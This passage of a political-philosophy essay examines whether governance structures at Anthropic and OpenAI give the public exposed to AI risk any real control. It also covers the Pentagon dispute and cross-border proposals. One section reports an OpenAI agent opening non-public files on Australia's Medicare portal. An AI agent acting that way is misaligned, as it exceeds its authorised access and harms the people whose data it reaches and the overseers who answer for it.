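Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware's General Corporation Law, and so is OpenAI's business arm. Section 362 requires such a company to name a specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. Section 365 requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and that public benefit.

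The people affected by a developer's conduct clearly include the public it puts at risk. But under section 365, directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit or in the company's conduct. So Anthropic's directors must consider a stranger's safety, but they do not owe that duty to her, and she cannot sue them for neglecting it.

Under section 367, only stockholders who together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares can sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so 2 per cent was worth about $19 billion. Anthropic sold shares to the public that November at $83 each, and at that price $2 million buys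 about 24,100 shares. In principle, 24,100 people could buy one share each and sue together, although they would be suing as investors and not as people at risk.

A lawsuit against the directors would probably fail. Their decision meets the standard if it is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve it. Suppose they read a long report on a new model, conclude that it carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, and release it because a rival is about to release something similar. Many people would call that reckless, but to rule against the directors on that ground, a court would have to find that no sensible person could have agreed with the decision. Owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so directors who stand to gain from the release may still count as disinterested.

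The same leniency protects directors who choose caution. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the effect on the public. Delaware law therefore allows a developer's directors to give up profit for safety but hardly ever requires them to.

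Section 366 requires the company to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the public benefit. The company does not have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require this.

A company can also change its purpose or abandon its public benefit status. Section 363 used to require two-thirds of the stock to approve giving up that status, but Delaware's legislature removed the requirement in 2020. Once the directors propose the change, a majority of the voting stock can now approve it, unless the charter requires a larger vote.

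Anthropic has already reworded its purpose once. Its 2021 charter referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). The change looks harmless, but the people it was meant to benefit had no part in making it.

### The founders' share and the trust's share

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At the opening price of $111.50, the company was worth around $2 trillion.

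The buyers received Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, so the Class A shares together never carry more than 49.9 per cent, however many Anthropic issues. The Class F share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. The members decide by majority how to vote, so any four of them can outvote all the other shareholders, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Based on figures in Financial Express, the seven hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options, or roughly an eighth of the company.

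The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Anthropic's single Class T share. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The share pays them nothing but gives the trustees power over a majority of the board.

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe its rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The company chose the first trustees, who then began choosing their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms and must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. They can ask Anthropic for information, but it may refuse in order to protect customers' confidences or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

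La Nación reports that the trust elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors by itself, although most accounts say it elects four. The other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but it can neither appoint nor remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

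Daniela Amodei can sit on that committee because of a Nasdaq exemption. A listed company normally needs an independent nominating committee, but a "controlled company" does not. KSL explains that Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust can elect most of its board. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore legally allows a founder to help block the trust's choice for the seat that completes that majority.

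Suppose the trustees believe the founders are about to release a dangerous model. They cannot order Anthropic to stop, and NDTV Profit notes that the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Amodei. They can urge their three directors to act and replace any who refuse, but those directors have only three of the board's seven votes. If the seventh director votes with those three, the board can stop the release or dismiss Amodei. If she sides with the founders, the trustees lose four to three and need the committee's consent to remove her.

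The founders cannot easily replace the seventh director either, since the trust has to nominate her successor. A conscientious director could therefore be a check on both sides. But the public would depend on one person it did not choose and whom the founders had probably approved.

The trustees must also be able to recognise a dangerous model. When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined them in 2026, the other three were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and the jurist Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. They have a good deal of experience running institutions, but thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

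The founders' control will eventually end. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if, for example, they leave Anthropic or sell too many shares. The special share begins to expire once no more than two founders or their successors remain, and takes about three years to expire fully. The trust would then have far more influence. But if AI progresses as quickly as Anthropic expects, the most dangerous decisions may come before then.

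### Who can overrule the trust

Long before the listing, critics worried that investors could get rid of the trust. Morley and colleagues had disclosed that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. They described this as a failsafe against the trustees and a protection for stockholders. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. At the time, nobody outside the company knew how large a majority was needed.

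AI Lab Watch then obtained Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. Its article *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* gives the thresholds for changing the trust's rights in the charter that were due to apply from November 2025. A change would need the approval of three-quarters of the board, and either 85 per cent of the voting power or 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock together with large shares of two groups of investors' stock. On a board of five, three-quarters means four directors. The trust could elect three of the five, so at least two of its choices would have to agree. This protection was much stronger than critics had feared.

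The charter was not the only document that mattered, however. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement. Stockholders had some right to enforce that agreement, and the author suspected that they could use this right to get their way. A later update to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported an independent person's view, which the author had not verified, that the right was a normal feature of Delaware law and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules.

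Another problem is who can enforce the trust. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can take the trustees to court, such as the children in a family trust, but Anthropic's trust has a purpose instead. Morley and colleagues say that the company can enforce it, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. They mention no such right for the public, although the trust's purpose is to benefit humanity.

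The listing changed who might overrule the trust. Amazon and Google, whose stakes are each worth more than $100 billion, received shares with no ordinary votes, so they are now less of a threat to it. Class A shareholders would need the founders' support to win any general vote. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which have votes only on certain matters. thezvi says these shares are almost entirely proportional to the stock the employees have pledged to charity.

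If thezvi is right, insiders can overrule Anthropic's trust, as critics feared outside investors would. That may be safer in some ways, because an employee who has promised her shares to charity has less to gain personally from a higher share price. Employees may also know more about the dangers than the trustees do. But a trust that the founders and their staff can overrule is a weak check on the founders when the staff have confidence in them.

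### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how strongly employees may support a chief executive. At the time, a non-profit board controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. In November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence, and they needed no one's permission to do so.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign to bring Altman back to OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, took part along with venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, who held valuable equity. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. After five days Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

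The board had a stronger legal power than Anthropic's trust has now, but could not use it with impunity. If the directors had held firm, nearly all their employees might have left to build the same systems at Microsoft. The episode is good evidence that investors can overrule a board without having the votes. But an outside law firm later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal, so the episode is poor evidence that investors will overrule a board on safety.

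The public had no part in the directors' decision or its reversal. The directors said little about why they had acted, and the people who forced them to back down had jobs, shares or investments to protect. Pettit would count the staff's threat as an external check on the board, but that check served the staff.

Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't. His answer was less reassuring for anyone who hoped the trust could quickly remove a reckless chief executive than for people who wanted Amodei to keep his job. A coalition of founders and employees like the one that got Altman reinstated could now apparently defeat Anthropic's trust in a formal vote, without threatening to resign.

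### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time. Formally, the foundation has more power than Anthropic's trust, which needs a committee's consent for its fourth director.

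OpenAI could not easily make this change alone. A charity controlled the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, so both could have challenged the plan in court. OpenAI gave them several undertakings in return for their not doing so:

- When directors of the company decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
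- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a danger, and can halt a release that would otherwise be permissible.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but is not one of the company's directors.
- The company must give advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

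The rule about considering only the mission is stricter than section 365, which would let directors weigh safety against profit. The committee's power to halt a release is also more direct than any power Anthropic's trustees have. The committee could have held Astra back if it had disagreed with OpenAI's judgement that the model was safe enough.

The main weakness is that the two boards had almost the same members. When the new structure took effect, everyone on the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. A director who had voted for a risky plan at the company would have to help the foundation decide whether to remove him for it. The foundation is legally separate from the company, but directors on both boards will find it hard to question their own decisions.

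The attorneys general are more independent, and voters in both states elect them. This gives some of the people at risk an indirect influence that neither Anthropic's founders nor its trustees provide. But most of the people at risk live elsewhere, and few voters choose an attorney general for her views on AI. The officials were also able to bargain with OpenAI over its structure only because it had begun as a charity. Anthropic never was one, so it did not have to bargain with them.

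Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and had given it tens of millions of dollars, sued in 2024 to hold it to its original purpose. He argued that Altman and others had broken their promise to develop AI as a charity for the public's benefit. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the restructuring while the case continued, and it went ahead that October. Musk based his claims partly on his donations and on what he said OpenAI's leaders had promised him. Someone who faced the risk but had given nothing would have had no comparable case. Musk also owned a rival developer, xAI, so he had commercial reasons to want OpenAI to lose.

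### Who wrote the limits and who can enforce them

The five questions about self-imposed limits have the following answers for these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs | What the exposed public can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit purpose | The company, within Delaware's rules | The directors and a majority of the voting stock, unless the charter asks for more | Stockholders with enough shares | A lawsuit the directors would probably win | Criticise, or buy shares |
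| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic and its lawyers | The trustees with the stockholders, or reportedly the founders with the employees | The trustees, by replacing directors; the company and some stockholders, against the trustees | Some directors' seats | Criticise |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | OpenAI's founders | The board | The board, in law; in practice only if staff and investors accepted its decision | For Altman, five days out of his job | Criticise |
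| OpenAI's foundation and undertakings | OpenAI, after negotiating with two states | OpenAI, with notice to the attorneys general of significant changes | The foundation and the attorneys general | Directors' seats, a halted release or a state lawsuit | Criticise, and vote for attorneys general in two states |

The founders' share is not in the table because it binds other people rather than the founders, as Elster might have expected. It prevents investors from outvoting the seven co-founders, who have given up very little of their own power.

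Supporters of these structures often call them independent but don't always say from whom. All of them give the mission some independence from investors. Anthropic's structure is particularly thorough in this respect, since even someone who bought every Class A share could not win a general vote. The founders' share does not make the mission any more independent of management, because the founders are the management. Anthropic's trust provides a little independence from management, but this depends heavily on the seventh director. OpenAI's foundation could legally replace every director, but this is less likely because its board overlaps with the company's, and Kolter's committee is probably the stronger safeguard.

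The exposed public has almost no control. Only the undertakings to the attorneys general give it any, and that control is indirect. Anthropic's trustees might well care more about strangers than the average voter does, but this would not be enough on Pettit's later account, because strangers cannot choose, instruct or remove the trustees. Even his 1997 account would be hard to satisfy, since the trustees do not have to ask the public what its interests are.

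Anderson would find these decisions less private now, but mostly for investors. As a listed company, Anthropic must publish its accounts and disclose much about its business. Gadinis expects the resulting questions to make the company more open, perhaps as effectively as any special share would. Members of the public exposed to the risk can read the answers too, but they still have no right to ask about a release that does not matter to investors.

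### The case for keeping investors out

Defenders of these structures can reasonably say that they limit pressure from investors, which is one of the most dangerous pressures a developer faces. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders recognised that AI companies did not yet face the outside laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. If governments have not acted, it is better for a developer to be able to refuse its investors.

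In its defence, Anthropic can cite its decision in April 2026 to withhold its most capable model. It also told investors that it had chosen not to develop image and video generators, which would have made money, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. It warned them that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense, and shareholders who object cannot replace Amodei with someone more focused on profit.

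The possible benefit is large. The hypothetical Developer B ran a yearly risk of disaster of 1 in 10,000, which it could raise to 1 in 100 whenever it liked. Suppose that pressure from investors gives it a 20 per cent chance of doing so this year, and that a share structure like Anthropic's would reduce this to 5 per cent. B's overall risk is then:

- with the pressure, 0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.00208, or about 1 in 480
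- with the protection, 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,680

Carter and Kramer would regard this protection as a real gain. Republicans who care about people's lives should welcome it too, since a slave would rather have a kind master whose creditors can't force him to be cruel.

Investors sometimes make a company less reckless, although the calculation assumes the opposite. The Straits Times reports that activist shareholders tried for years to raise the issue of children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, while the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The activists could not win because Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes. That degree of control lets a founder ignore investors who are worried about safety as well as those who only want more profit.

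Share classes also do little about a company's existing financial commitments. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. If its revenue fell, the founders would still control 50.1 per cent of the votes, but they would have to find the money to meet these commitments. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. She also doubts that people inside Silicon Valley's bubble know how to measure that benefit.

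The day before Anthropic's listing, about 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling the company reckless (The National, *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, 2026). They were particularly worried about AI systems that help build their successors. Signing gave them no standing with the founders, the trustees or a Delaware court, and the sale went ahead on schedule.

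On the day of the IPO, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its systems safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' share makes the promise about business pressure easier to believe. He may have been thinking of political pressure from a president who wants a dangerous model released early, which most people would want him to resist, but political pressure is also how people who own no shares in a company get a legislature to restrain it.

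## What outside control requires, and whether it moves the domination to the state

The special shares, trusts and charters at Anthropic and OpenAI give the people at risk almost no say. A check on a company counts as outside control only if the company cannot remove it and the people subject to the company's power can influence it. A state can easily meet the first condition, since it can close a company down. Whether it meets the second depends on who controls the state.

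### Pettit's conditions

On Pettit's view, a company stops dominating people when laws limit what it can do to them and they have an equal share of control over those laws. He does not expect the company to hold an election among everyone it affects, so his conditions are mostly about governments. His 2024 account describes three kinds of control that citizens need over the people who govern them.

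Disciplinary control limits what officials can do in the first place, through entrenched rights, checks and balances and the rule of law. It also includes a "rule of common reasons", under which officials must justify their decisions on grounds that everyone accepts as relevant. A regulator could defend its approval of a new model by citing tests that found little danger, but not by citing the developer's donation to the president's campaign.

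Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions they dislike. It requires courts, independent journalists, freedom to organise and protest, and enough information to know what to object to.

Selectional control is control over who holds office. Pettit wants voters to elect the people who make general laws. But he thinks governments should appoint officials with a single task, such as judges or those who set interest rates, because people running for these jobs would be tempted to please their supporters. An appointed AI regulator could therefore meet his conditions, provided it worked openly and had to answer for its decisions.

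Citizens must also be able to change the system itself, but no group may use a change to shut others out. A country that let only engineers vote on AI would fail this condition, however good their judgement.

Pettit's tough-luck test brings these conditions together. Suppose a regulator approves a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and a woman who thinks this is too dangerous has campaigned against it. She can put her defeat down to bad luck if she had as much influence over the law as anyone else, the regulator had to give acceptable reasons, and she can go on challenging the decision. That would not be true if the head of the regulator was hoping for a job at the company. She would also have cause for resentment if the officials didn't have to care about people like her, because Pettit is concerned with indifference as well as hostility.

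### Five devices

Five checks might give the exposed public some control over a frontier developer. The table shows whether the public can influence each check and whether the company can escape it.

| Device | Can the exposed public influence it? | Can the company escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability suits | Yes, but usually only after an injury | Partly, since it cannot pay more than it is worth |
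| Audits required by statute | Indirectly, through the legislature | Not the audit, though perhaps its consequences |
| Enforcement of the EU AI Act | Europeans can, indirectly | Yes, by keeping a model off the European market |
| Opt-in certification | Very little | Yes, by not opting in |
| Voluntary consultation | Only if the company listens | Yes, by ignoring it |

A lawsuit is the only check here that a member of the public can use without first persuading an official or a company to act. A developer might use its terms of service to send a customer to private arbitration, but a bystander never agreed to those terms. But courts seldom compensate people for a danger that has not yet hurt them, so the right to sue gives a bystander little control over whether a company releases a model.

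A company can also avoid paying for damage that exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $2 trillion, so its own expected loss is $2 billion. If it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend $3 billion on removing the risk, even though the public would gain far more than that. Legislators could reduce this gap by making developers buy insurance, but insurers could also pay only a limited amount.

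Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires outside audits. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, but a company cannot opt out of a statute. The public's influence depends on the details of the audit, such as who chooses the auditor, who can read the findings and what happens to a company that does badly. California's SB 53 already requires companies to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. Audits that check only whether they do so would make those rules more reliable without giving anyone else a part in writing them.

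The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and call on the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Europeans have some influence over the Commission, because the parliament they elect must approve its members and can dismiss them. But the Act's rules on supervising general-purpose models give an explicit right to complain only to businesses that build on the models, not to people who merely bear the risk.

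A developer that finds the Act too strict can keep its model off the European market. Europeans would then go without the model but still face much of the risk, since a disaster that began in California might reach Europe. The Act also excludes research and tests done before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover an accident during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. The government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies, and developers could choose whether to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users did with its models. California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, took a similar approach.

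This arrangement suits developers better than the exposed public. If a criminal used a certified model to empty someone's bank account, the victim could lose her right to sue the developer, though she had no part in choosing the certifier or setting its standards. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing to be lax, but a developer that disliked every certifier could stay out.

Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. This is a reason to let private specialists inspect AI companies, but not to let the companies decide whether to be inspected. A legislature could make certification compulsory and still allow several bodies to compete. It could also adopt Ball's sensible suggestion of regulating the whole firm instead of individual models, so that inspectors could examine systems the company uses only internally.

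Companies can also consult the public voluntarily. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic later drew on this work when it added a disability rights principle to those it uses to train Claude. The participants may well have improved Claude, but Anthropic chose the question and decided which answers to use. Pettit suggests that the law could require governments to consult citizens' assemblies. A law could also require developers to consult such assemblies and respond publicly before releasing a model.

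### From dominium to imperium

People who distrust governments will say that outside control only replaces *dominium* (private domination) with *imperium* (domination by the state). A government, unlike OpenAI, can put people in prison, and one that can stop a company from releasing a model may also be able to tell it whom to serve. AI could make a dominating government much worse by helping it watch its citizens and fight without soldiers who might refuse an order.

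Pettit replies that a state does not dominate people merely by existing. Everyone has to live under some state, but he regards this as an unintended result of history, not something anyone willed. Domination depends on whether the state's officials can make laws as they please. If citizens share control over those officials equally, the laws are more like Bob's refusal to hand back Andrea's key. Simpson argues that citizens who could control a state could also gang up on one another, but this gives no special reason to leave AI companies alone.

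The strength of Pettit's reply depends on the state in question. In practice, rich citizens usually have more influence than poor ones, and AI companies can afford lobbyists. A law that gave officials wide discretion over developers could make the problem worse, particularly if those officials also wanted to use the models. Republicans therefore have reason to separate the people who decide whether a model is safe from the people who buy it for the army or the police.

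But the objection assumes that a government without AI laws has little power over AI companies. Such a government can still withdraw contracts, declare emergencies and use national security laws written for other purposes. If it doesn't regulate developers through published rules, it may instead control them by threatening to use these powers.

### The Pentagon's label

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made such threats against Anthropic in 2026. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic let the department use Claude for some purposes denied to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But it always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans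 and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can select and kill people without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those two.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply-chain risk, a category that Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

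Both sides appealed to democracy. Amodei accepted that the department, not companies, makes military decisions, but he said that AI could undermine democratic values in a few cases and that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely. Anthropic had also told the department that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. It said it could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

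On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the label and barred the military's contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He said the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

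A republican could agree with Hegseth that Anthropic's founders have no mandate to decide how the army fights. But a lawful use of AI is not necessarily under the public's control, especially if the law is older than the technology. Congress could have decided what surveillance to allow, through rules that bound the department and all its suppliers.

### Two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had acted without giving it a proper chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a copy once the department had it. She said the department was free to choose another supplier, but that national security was not "a blank check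 to punish and retaliate against government critics".

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". But the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. It said the question under the statute was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

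The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government needed to win only once to create trouble for contractors who use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's opposition on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

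Anthropic made the same republican complaint about the government that critics make about Anthropic, and it had good grounds. Judge Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance", the kind of hostile will that Pettit's test is meant to exclude. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, one of his under-secretaries was still telling Amodei they were "very close" to an agreement.

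Anthropic could at least contest its treatment, with expensive lawyers and some success, while other people could only advise the judges. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs on Anthropic's side from former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, employees of OpenAI and Google, and Ball. But the courts had to decide how the government may treat a contractor, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the label, it weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war. It did not include the people whom the military might watch in that comparison.

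### Whether Anthropic's rule protected anyone

Anthropic's two restrictions may have given Americans some protection while the department accepted them, since using Claude for mass surveillance would have broken a contract. Carter and Kramer would credit the company with making such uses less likely. But Anthropic could not technically enforce the restrictions or see what the department did with Claude, so it had to trust the department to comply.

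The department could also use other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many who had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included its own "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. If he was right, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which company supplied the military and had less effect on what the military could do.

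The department also says that, in a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told it to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, Americans' protection depended on what Anthropic's executives decided on each call. Those executives could have been much more careful than the generals, but the people at risk had no more control over them.

So the rule came closer to determining who would dominate the public than to ending that domination. It gave Anthropic the final decision, which the department took back when it rejected the rule. Americans would have had a share in the decision only if a law had bound both Anthropic and the department.

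The refusal was still useful. It alerted Americans to a demand that they could then ask Congress to forbid, and contestatory control depends on such information. Judge Lin protected a company's freedom to turn down a government and say why, and republicans have good reason to do the same. If every developer were afraid to refuse, the country would be more exposed to *imperium*. But checking the government does not put a company under the public's control.

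### The Medicare files

Anthropic's rule against mass surveillance covered only Americans, and its terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence. People in other countries are generally in a weaker position because they have no vote over the company or its government.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. SBS News reported in September that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had made this public (*OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). A parliamentary hearing followed. In an October headline, The Straits Times described OpenAI as "contrite" but said it had avoided the "full public glare".

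An Australian who relies on Medicare can't easily leave it, even if American software worries her. She can't vote for the US Congress or for the attorneys general who obtained undertakings from OpenAI. Her parliament gave her some contestatory control by asking the company to explain itself, but it did so months after the incident, and people in another country had decided which agents to run and how to contain them. Australia can punish a foreign company that breaks Australian law and can restrict the company's sales, but neither power would give Australians a share in deciding what OpenAI trains next.

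There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wished Australians harm. But Australians would find it hard to see the incident as bad luck under a fair system, because they had no say in the American laws that governed the company's work. Australia is also a rich ally of the United States, with customers OpenAI wants to keep. A small, poor country might have had more trouble getting the company to attend a hearing.

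Foreign laws can protect Australians without giving them any influence. If the European Commission made OpenAI contain its agents better everywhere, Australians would be safer too. But like the tenants whose landlord must obey a distant ministry, they would still be dominated on Pettit's later account.

### Republican proposals across borders

In their 2015 edited collection *Domination and Global Political Justice*, Buckinx, Trejo-Mathys and Waligore include global corporations among the agents that can dominate people in other countries. They distinguish three approaches to the problem. An international approach aims to stop states or peoples from dominating one another. A transnational approach also covers bodies that operate across borders, such as corporations. A cosmopolitan approach aims at non-domination for every individual.

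Pettit thinks that peoples should live under an international order that protects them from one another and from multinational bodies. On this view, Australians would rely on their own government to represent them, and it could join other governments to do what none could do alone. For example, since a developer could ignore one small market more easily than twenty, twenty countries might agree to stop buying from any developer that concealed a break-in from one of them.

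This works best for people whose governments represent them. Someone living under a dictator gains little control over OpenAI when she is represented in negotiations by the dictator, who may care more about obtaining the technology than about her safety. The developers' home states can also refuse to join.

In *Democracy Across Borders* (2007), James Bohman gives individuals a more direct role. He argues that people need at least the power to begin a public deliberation about decisions that affect them, rather than only respond to other people's proposals. With that power, a group of Australian patients might be able to make an international body investigate the Medicare incident without first persuading their government to ask. They would have some control over the agenda, but not over the outcome.

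A single world regulator could bind every developer, but it would deepen the worry about *imperium*, because no one could move beyond its reach and each person would have only a tiny share of control over it. In the same collection, Terry Macdonald makes a republican case for pluralism among global institutions. Several bodies could check one another, although a developer might play them off against each other.

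Countries already use a more modest arrangement for environmental dangers. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a project likely to do significant harm across a border, such as a nuclear power station, must notify the countries at risk. It must also give their public an opportunity to comment equivalent to its own public's. A similar treaty on AI could give Australians the right to be notified of a dangerous model and to object on the same terms as Americans. This would make the decision less private in Anderson's sense, but it would not give Australians a vote. The treaty would also bind only the countries that joined it, and the United States signed the Espoo Convention but never ratified it.
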